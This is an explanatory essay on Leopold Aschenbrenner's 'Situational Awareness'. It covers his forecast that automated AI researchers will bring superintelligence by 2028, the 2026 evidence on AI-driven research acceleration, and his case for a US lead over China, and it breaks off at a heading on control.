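# Leopold Aschenbrenner's case in Situational Awareness for a US lead through automated AI researchers

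## The forecast that AI will automate AI research

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on artificial intelligence (AI) that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. He forecasts that AI systems will take over AI research around 2027 or 2028 and then improve AI so quickly that by 2030 there will be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He also argues that the United States must build it before China does.

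Aschenbrenner, who comes from Germany, writes on his website that he once researched economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and the essays draw on that training. According to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*, he entered Columbia University at 15, graduated as valedictorian at 19, and worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people.

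OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He says he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers, which he describes as normal practice at the time. He thinks the real cause was a memo warning that foreign states could steal OpenAI's algorithmic secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model). OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

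Alongside the essays, he launched a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, that bets on the future he describes. His spokesperson told Goldman that almost all of his net worth is in the fund, so he gains if investors come to share his view, but he can also lose money. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, though it was up 88.5% for the year through September.

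Aschenbrenner's title refers to an awareness that he estimated a few hundred people had in 2024, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. He wanted governments and investors to have it too. One AI governance expert told Goldman that the essays mostly did a very good job of packaging what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs.

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that if AI keeps improving at the pace of the past decade, it will be able to do the job of an AI researcher by about 2027. Labs could then run many millions of automated researchers at once and make a decade of progress in a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, so Aschenbrenner argues that the "free world" has to reach it before the Chinese Communist Party. He identifies several obstacles: the computing clusters will cost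 trillions of dollars, the labs guard their secrets badly, and nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people. He concludes that no startup can handle this and that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of AGI effort of its own, which he calls The Project. Two essays make the forecast, four cover the challenges, one describes The Project, and a short closing piece considers what follows if he is right.

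### Counting orders of magnitude

The first essay in *Situational Awareness*, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, extends trend lines toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). People use the term loosely, but Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and more broadly nearly any job that a person can do remotely. He measures the distance to AGI in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a tenfold change, so a factor of 100,000 is five OOMs.

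Aschenbrenner counts effective compute, which is the computing power ("compute") used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithm. Companies train a model by running enormous amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the data well. More computing power or a better algorithm produces a better model. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power has the same effect as using ten times as many chips.

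The computing power used to train the leading models has grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or threefold, for a decade and a half, mainly because companies have spent more. Aschenbrenner takes his figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 (2023) as GPT-2 (2019). Algorithms have improved at a similar rate. In image recognition, where researchers published most of their work, the computing power needed for a given result fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI found a similar but less certain trend for language models. Aschenbrenner adds the gains from computing power and algorithms to get a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He roughly compares GPT-2's ability to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's.

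He expects another 3 to 6 OOMs in the four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. The two trends alone would give 4. He reaches 5 because he leans towards the larger of two computing clusters he thinks possible. It would cost $100 billion or more and add 3 OOMs of computing power, while the smaller would cost tens of billions and add 2.

He also counts gains from what he calls unhobbling, which means removing obvious limits on what a model can do with the ability it already has. Early chatbots had to answer mathematics problems immediately, without working through them. Prompting them to reason step by step was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on such problems. On a set of practical tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the score rose from 5% with the bare GPT-4 model to nearly 40% after developers added further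 training, tools and supporting software.

Aschenbrenner does not put these gains on his scale, but his forecast depends on them because he expects them to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague. The largest gain he foresees comes from models thinking for longer. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he equates human thought with about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of work, and millions of tokens would equal months.

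The step from OOMs to abilities is the weak part of the forecast. The count of effective compute doesn't show that five more OOMs would produce an AI researcher; that claim rests on the comparison with schoolchildren, which Aschenbrenner himself calls highly imperfect. He also sees a "very real chance" that progress will stall because the internet is running out of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while a cleaned-up copy of much of the public web held about 30 trillion. He guesses that the labs will get around this limit by having models practise on problems and learn from the results. Kannegieter (2024), an early critic, wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security* that such assumptions needed further scrutiny.

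In an addendum, Aschenbrenner explains why he focuses on this decade. He is unsure how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI will take, but the 2020s should cover about ten. After the early 2030s the pace must drop, because spending cannot grow much beyond trillion-dollar clusters. If AGI has not arrived by then, it may be a long way off.

### From one automated job to 100 million researchers

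The second essay in *Situational Awareness*, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, takes AGI as given and considers what would follow. Aschenbrenner argues that AI needs to automate only one job at first, AI research. An AI researcher reads the literature, thinks of an idea, programs an experiment, interprets the result and starts again, all on a computer. Some of the field's biggest advances were also very simple; one amounted to replacing f(x) with f(x) + x in the layers of a network. Once AI systems can do this job, they can work on whatever still holds AI back elsewhere, including in robotics. This is his reply to people who doubt that AI will transform the world, who often point to work it cannot do, such as plumbing or laboratory biology. The mathematician I. J. Good made a similar argument in 1965, writing that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence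 explosion".

How many automated researchers there would be depends on the number of chips. By 2027 Aschenbrenner expects fleets equivalent to tens of millions of A100s, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s. A footnote converts these into people:

- An A100 costs about $1 an hour, so the fleet costs tens of millions of dollars an hour.
- OpenAI charged about $0.03 for 1,000 tokens from its GPT-4 Turbo model, or 33,000 tokens to the dollar. At that price the fleet yields roughly one trillion tokens an hour (30 million chips would do it).
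- A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour.
- One trillion divided by 6,000 is about 170 million, which he rounds to 200 million human-equivalents working day and night. If the lab keeps half the chips for experiments, 100 million remain.

Aschenbrenner's estimate depends on the price per token staying at its 2024 level as models grow. He expects this because GPT-4 cost about as much at its release as the far weaker GPT-3 did at its own, and because better algorithms should roughly cancel the cost of larger models. His figure of 100 tokens a minute is a guess based on the speed of a person's inner monologue. He says the exact figures hardly matter, and even a result ten times too high would leave 10 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human ones at a leading lab. The calculation measures only the amount of thinking. The claim that this thinking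 would be as good as a researcher's comes from the first essay.

A lab could also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses a rule from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a lab can replace k³ parallel copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k at about 5, the lab has 125 times fewer copies, each 25 times as fast. Starting from 100 million copies at about five times human speed, the lab would get roughly a million copies at 100 times human speed, each doing a year's work in a few days. The footnote seems to mistake 100 million human-equivalents for 100 million copies. A copy at five times human speed already counts as five human-equivalents, so the lab would start with 20 million copies and end up with about 160,000. Aschenbrenner expects better algorithms to make up such losses soon, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times as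 fast as the original GPT-4 a year after it, with similar results on reasoning tests.

Aschenbrenner forecasts a speedup that is small relative to the size of the automated workforce. Human researchers improve algorithms by 0.5 OOMs a year, so a decade of their progress is 5 OOMs. To achieve that in one year, the automated researchers would have to make progress ten times as fast as the humans, with something like a million times the research effort. They could also read every paper in the field, and a lab could train one of them and copy it. Five OOMs is about the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and this gain would start from a system already as good as the best researchers.

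### The bottlenecks

Aschenbrenner spends much of the essay explaining why a million times more research effort will not produce a million times more progress. The obstacle he takes most seriously is limited experiment compute, the computing power available for testing ideas. Research requires testing ideas as well as thinking of them, and the automated researchers would have no more chips for tests than the humans before them, so they might spend much of their time waiting for results.

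Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of each chip. They could test ideas at small scale and extrapolate, as Google's researchers did when they trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight chips in a few days. By 2027, "small" would mean the size of GPT-4, and a lab's training cluster could run 100,000 experiments of that size in a year. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would save a factor of three to ten on most projects. Experience also helps researchers avoid unnecessary experiments. An intern at one lab kept proposing experiments whose results a senior colleague could already predict. Each gain in efficiency would also let the automated researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

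His friend James Bradbury made the objection that Aschenbrenner found most compelling. Bradbury argued that universities have tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers who contribute little to progress at the leading labs, probably because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that the number of strong academics is more like thousands, that until recently most of them did not work on language models, and that they do not know what the labs know. He also cites a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI without gaining a large lead. None of this measures how well researchers' thinking can substitute for chips. The tenfold figure, which determines the speed of the whole intelligence explosion, is a judgement.

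The tasks that AI automates last could also limit how much research speeds up. If AI does 70% of a job instantly and people still do the remaining 30%, the job goes at most 3.3 times as fast. Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning and expects AI's abilities to be uneven, so that it codes better than any engineer but still has blind spots elsewhere. He thinks closing the gaps will take a couple of years. By then, he expects the systems to be well beyond human level at the easier parts of the work, which is one reason he thinks they will use chips so well.

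Algorithmic efficiency must also have a physical limit. Another 25 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement would mean training GPT-4 with about ten arithmetic operations, which is absurd. Five more OOMs would take only another decade at the current rate, and Aschenbrenner thinks plenty of waste remains. Llama 3 used as much computation to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard problem, and people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need.

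### Do ideas run out faster than researchers multiply?

The remaining objection, from economics, is that ideas get harder to find, so each further order of magnitude of progress takes more effort than the last. Automated researchers might then only keep progress at its old pace, or speed it up briefly. Aschenbrenner accepts the model behind this objection but disputes the numbers. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much further progress a given increase in effort yields.

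At 0.5 OOMs a year, algorithms become 100 times as efficient in four years. Over a similar period, the number of people doing the relevant work at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold, from tens to hundreds. If the efficiency of algorithms, A, grows in proportion to E^r, where E is the research effort measured by that number of people, then r is 2.

If AI does the research, algorithms that are 100 times as efficient allow the same chips to run 100 times as many automated researchers. Achieving the next hundredfold gain at the same pace requires only ten times as many, so each gain comes faster than the one before. Progress sustains itself as long as r is above 1. If r were below 1, each hundredfold gain would take more than a hundredfold increase in effort, and progress would slow down.

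Aschenbrenner calls this napkin math. He is not sure that headcount, adjusted for quality, grew tenfold, and a smaller increase would imply even higher returns. But the calculation also attributes all of the progress to researchers, although on his own trend the computing power behind leading models grew about 100-fold in four years. If some of the progress came from having more chips for experiments, the returns to effort alone are lower than 2. He notes that the researchers Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman reached similar conclusions with growth models, as did Epoch AI. Shulman has since become director of research at Aschenbrenner's hedge fund.

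He has a fallback argument that does not require r to be above 1. The one-time jump from hundreds of researchers to 100 million is so large that it should bring several OOMs of progress even if the chain reaction then dies out. With r at only 0.5, a million times the effort would still make algorithms 1,000 times as efficient. A lab might need thousands of researchers within four years to keep progress at its old rate, and he argues that it would be an odd coincidence if an increase to 100 million were just enough to do the same.

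### Two timetables

On the fast timetable AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. Aschenbrenner rules out an explosion overnight, and expects the passage from fully automated research to superintelligence to take about a year, perhaps only months and at most a few years. The slower timetable allows for the tasks that resist automation:

| Period | What AI can do | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
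| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's work, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times normal |
| 2027/28 | More than 90% of a researcher's work | Over 3 times normal |
| 2028/29 | All of a researcher's work, leading to superintelligence | Over 10 times normal |

The two differ by a year or so, and both put superintelligence before 2030. According to Dina, Aschenbrenner kept to the earlier date in a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, saying he expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. But his estimate of the current pace is closer to the slower timetable. In the same letter, he put AI progress at 1.5 to 2 times its past rate and forecast about three years' worth of progress in 2027, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article from Tencent's technology news service.

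## Whether automated research is speeding up AI progress

Aschenbrenner and most of his critics agree that AI is taking over parts of AI research. They disagree about how much this speeds up progress while compute for experiments stays scarce. Until 2026, both sides relied mostly on models and analogies. They now have measurements too, though the most detailed come from a single company.

### Early doubts about the researcher itself

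In 2024 the more basic objection was that AI would not be able to do the research at all. Kannegieter argued that language models match patterns and do not reason. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that models cannot solve from memory, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of five-digit arithmetic problems right. Models also made things up, and he thought an automated researcher that built on its own fabrications would soon be useless. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating work like their own by 2060.

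The objection about reasoning has not held up. The podcaster Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

Another of Kannegieter's points has held up better. Aschenbrenner hoped that models would learn by practice, as the program AlphaGo learned the board game Go. Kannegieter replied that every game of Go has a clear winner, while most tasks have no clear measure of success. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. Patel thinks AI research is largely that kind of work, because labs mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can measure both. But someone still has to decide which changes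 are worth testing.

### When progress feeds on itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, works out the economics of AI progress if AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Their r works like Aschenbrenner's, but they measure effort by all the research done to date. It is the number of times AI software doubles in capability when that total doubles. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

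If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and the explosion dies out. Even then, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the overall pace of AI progress when they wrote.

Eth and Davidson's best evidence for r comes from computer vision. Epoch AI compared the growth in training efficiency with the growth in the number of people publishing in the field, and got a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust upward because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, either of which could double r. Their best guess is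 about 1 to 4, "with high uncertainty", and the bottom of that range is at the threshold.

They name two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They expect both to slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

### The chips grew as well

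Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's own estimate of 2, because it counts people but not the chips they had for experiments.

As a rough calculation, suppose labour and experiment compute count equally, so that total research input is the square root of their product. On Aschenbrenner's figures, the relevant staff grew about tenfold in four years while algorithms became 100 times as efficient. If experiment compute grew 100-fold, in line with training compute, total input grew about 32-fold. The returns to research input are then about 1.3, meaning that each doubling of input yields about 1.3 doublings of efficiency. With chips held fixed, the returns to labour alone are half that, or 0.67, and progress would slow down because the returns are below 1.

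On these numbers, the returns to labour exceed 1 only if labour has more than two-thirds of the weight. Accounting for better algorithms making experiments need less compute does not lower that threshold, because they also did this during the past four years.

Aschenbrenner's fallback argument holds up better against this than his main one. With returns of 0.67, a million times the research effort would still make algorithms about 10,000 times as efficient, which is four of the five orders of magnitude he expects. But the formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If labs reach a point where they can't progress without the result of the next experiment, more researchers would add almost nothing. The central disagreement is over whether such a point exists, and historical growth rates cannot settle it because no lab has ever had a million researchers working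 with a chip budget of today's size.

AI researchers are divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, and 11 named compute as a possible constraint. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad.

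Researchers at the leading labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People in the labs have watched progress up close, but some interviewees pointed out that believers tend to join labs and that labs have investors to impress. Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part.

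In *From AGI to ASI*, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are more computing power, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI systems working together. The researchers discuss bottlenecks on each route and conclude only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out".

### What the labs measured in 2026

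Much of the evidence measures how much work AI is doing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because Claude wrote much of the code and the amount of code is a poor measure of its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

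METR (2026) also surveyed people about their own work that spring. Respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable at the median, and three times as fast. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these estimates.

None of this shows that models are improving faster. In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd still thought they probably weren't, at least not because of AI. He judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but not enough to cause a large acceleration.

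METR then looked for the effect on the models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

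That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices about the data, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, so it may not reflect progress on vaguer ones.

A single jump may also have produced much of the rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump when its Mythos model arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that hard to maintain. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

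The cause of the acceleration is harder to check than its pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for this attribution, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

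Progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, and the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

If METR is right about the cause, its result also says something about the bottleneck. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked backwards from it. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument goes as follows:

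- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not grow any faster, researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure might be about ten.

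Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speedup at about twelve times, so a roughly tenfold gain in labour may have doubled the rate of progress. By the same reasoning, making algorithms improve ten times as fast would require researchers to work 100 times as fast at first, and faster still as ideas ran out. Aschenbrenner's automated workforce would be far larger than that, but Cotra's figure describes researchers who do everything faster, and she stresses that a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

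The evidence makes it likely that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, perhaps by half and perhaps to more than double its earlier pace. The evidence for the industry as a whole is much weaker. The evidence also covers a period when people still directed most of the work, so it cannot show how much full automation would speed up progress.

### The letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner thinks the process he described has begun. His investor letter of 24 November relied heavily on Anthropic's figures. 晓静 reports that Anthropic's AI agents now work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and that each of its engineers delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. At OpenAI, agents work about eight days for every day a human works, up from 0.7 in May 2025. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, but that growth in computing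 power has not sped up in the same way, so he puts overall progress at 1.5 to 2 times its old pace.

Aschenbrenner forecasts three years' worth of progress for 2027, which is the median of his fund's model; the range is two to six years. According to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. Patel reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led just over 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

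The letter also contains the best argument against a rapid explosion in AI progress. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that researchers may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because chips remain scarce and some work needs human judgement. He thinks these limits will slow the acceleration but not stop it.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 is perhaps half a year ahead of the slower of his two timetables from 2024. He now puts superintelligence in 2028 instead of 2028/29, which is at most half a year ahead of that timetable. Faisal reports that Aschenbrenner calls this timing highly uncertain.

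*SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), a commentary republished by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, accepts that the evidence of automation is strong but calls the extrapolation fragile. AI companies supplied most of the data themselves, and Aschenbrenner extends straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Agent hours at Anthropic rose from 0.2 to 19 per researcher hour, but an hour of agent work does not produce a fixed amount of research. If it did, progress would have sped up far more than twofold.

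### The forecasts so far

Several of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts from 2024 have come true. The blogger Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked them against events up to May 2026:

| Forecast in June 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Models will gain greatly from thinking for longer | OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, within four months |
| Models will master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in "the next generation or two" | The best score rose from 60% to over 94% by May 2026 |
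| Electric power will limit US data centres more than chips will | Waits for large gas turbines reached six years, and makers sold out through 2027 |
| Natural gas will power the largest clusters despite tech companies' climate pledges | Meta ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5-gigawatt data centre |

The power forecast is the least clear-cut of these, because Aschenbrenner's letter still describes chips as scarce. Dubach thinks a careful reader of industry analysts could have worked out most of the forecasts, and that Aschenbrenner's contribution was to commit to dates and argue that the trends would compound. Stephen Witt went further in the *New Yorker*, crediting Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027 and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks (quoted in Prajan, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*).

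This record supports Aschenbrenner's method of extending trends in computing power and test scores. It provides much less evidence about the intelligence explosion, which depends on what happens once AI does the research.

His fund's results are even weaker evidence of whether automated research is speeding up AI progress. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, then lost 65% in the third quarter. Its biggest winners included makers of memory chips, whose shares can rise whenever companies spend heavily on data centres, whether or not AI automates research. The loss came largely from borrowing and failed hedges. The fund had bet against the chipmaker Micron to protect its holdings in two other memory companies, but Micron's shares fell much less than theirs, while software companies it had bet against rose by 30% to 50%. Dina reports that the fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended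 bets against shares.

The fund gives Aschenbrenner a stake in what people believe about Anthropic. It first invested in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion, and that investment had grown almost 15-fold at the price of Anthropic's 2026 stock-market listing. His wife is also chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, according to Prajan. His figures could still be right, though a rise in the share price would not confirm them. His forecast that Claude will do half of Anthropic's research by June 2027 is a better test, provided that outsiders can see how the company measures Claude's share.

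## Whether a US lead over China would buy safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could defeat any country without it, and that only a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. His critics in AI safety mostly agree that the danger is real and close. But they doubt that the winner of a race to superintelligence would control what it had built, and they think declaring a race would shorten the lead.

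### From a technical lead to a military one

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, one large enough to defeat a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, with little loss. Billions of automated scientists working on weapons would make decades of military progress in a few years. Robot factories would then build the weapons in enormous numbers.

Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks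 a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't address the hardest part of the claim, that a technological lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent. For that part, Aschenbrenner relies on inventions he thinks plausible. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. These inventions are conjecture, and they would have to work almost perfectly, because a few surviving warheads could still destroy cities.

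Mateusz, who examined the case for racing for the research group Convergence Analysis in May 2025, separates four claims that its advocates usually run together:

- An AI that gives one superpower a decisive advantage is possible.
- It would be good for the US to have it first.
- The US can build it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Building it is the best course even after rivals react.

Mateusz has most doubts about the third. The US was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to install the governments it wanted. Those wars show how hard it is to remake a weaker country, but Aschenbrenner's case requires only that the US be able to disarm China, or at least convince China that it could. If the US advantage falls short of that, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, with both sides better armed.

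Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics matter too. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would transform manufacturing as well, but he allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead. A country with a lead of only months would therefore have to rely on methods that need little industry, such as hacking an enemy's forces.

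### How China could compete

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models were only as good as those of second-tier American labs. He still expected China to become a serious competitor once its leaders grasped what was at stake, because it could build more than the US and steal the algorithms.

China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100. One of them, Huawei's Ascend 910B, performed about as well as an A100 and cost about $17,000. Nvidia's newer H100 was roughly three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so a Chinese buyer got a third to half as much computing power for the money. Aschenbrenner thought China could afford this. Manufacturing the processor accounts for under 5% of what Nvidia charges, and chips make up only 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre, so a more expensive manufacturing process would raise the total cost by a much smaller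 percentage than it raises the cost of the processor. He left open how many such chips China could produce.

Aschenbrenner was more confident that China could supply the electricity. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the entire US has.

Aschenbrenner expects better algorithms to give American labs an advantage equal to having a computing cluster ten or even 100 times as large, as long as they keep the algorithms secret. He rejects the argument that stolen algorithms would be useless without the experience of the people who developed them, saying that Chinese labs already know how to train large models and that someone could explain the rest in an hour's phone call. His greatest fear is that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion.

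Aschenbrenner's forecast about power has so far been more accurate than his forecast about chips. Emanuel Prodan, a US Air Force officer, writes in *The Code War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that China has the infrastructure but lacks the chips, and that the US has the opposite problem.

Chinese companies have also found a way to learn from American models without breaking into a lab. They use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic said in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. The method works only on models that outsiders can use, so it helps a follower catch up but does little to help it overtake the leader.

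### What two years would buy

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that a few months' lead could be decisive, so it would be tempted to cheat and would expect its rival to do the same. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the US and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a secret programme to build more would not have changed the balance. He thinks an agreement to hold back superintelligence would be as fragile as complete disarmament, which would have given the first country to cheat an enormous advantage.

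Aschenbrenner wants the US and its allies to be about two years ahead of China. At some point during the intelligence explosion, they might have to stop for six months to make sure their systems are safe, or move much of their computing power to safety research. If China keeps going at its own pace, a six-month pause would cut a two-year lead to 18 months. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put the US four months behind.

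The value of a lead also depends on how long the intelligence explosion lasts, which Aschenbrenner expects to be about a year. With a two-year lead, the US would finish its explosion a year before China's began, or six months before if the US paused for six months. With a two-month lead and no pause, the two explosions would overlap for ten months, and he thinks neither side would then dare to stop.

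Aschenbrenner proposes that the US offer China a deal once it is clear that the US will win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries get help with peaceful nuclear power if they give up the bomb.

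The offer would come at a dangerous moment, because China would be about to lose its nuclear deterrent. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, points out that a nuclear power in that position has reason to strike first, and that the US could hardly hide such a large project until it was too late for China to act. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous, and he intends the deal partly to remove them. But China would have little reason to trust an American promise of non-interference, since the advantage he describes would let the US break it with few consequences.

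Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues, in Mateusz's summary, that this danger follows from the case for racing itself. If superintelligence is decisive and governments know it, a government that expects to lose the race must act before its rival builds it.

*Against Aschenbrenner* uses the same reasoning to draw the hopeful conclusion that both countries may prefer to keep the nuclear balance they have, since neither has superintelligence yet or can be sure of winning. By contrast, the 1946 Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the US already had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not.

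Such an agreement would last only if each side could detect the other's secret projects. That is feasible while the most advanced AI needs huge data centres. But by Aschenbrenner's own estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, so cheating would become harder to detect.

### Whether the winner would be in control

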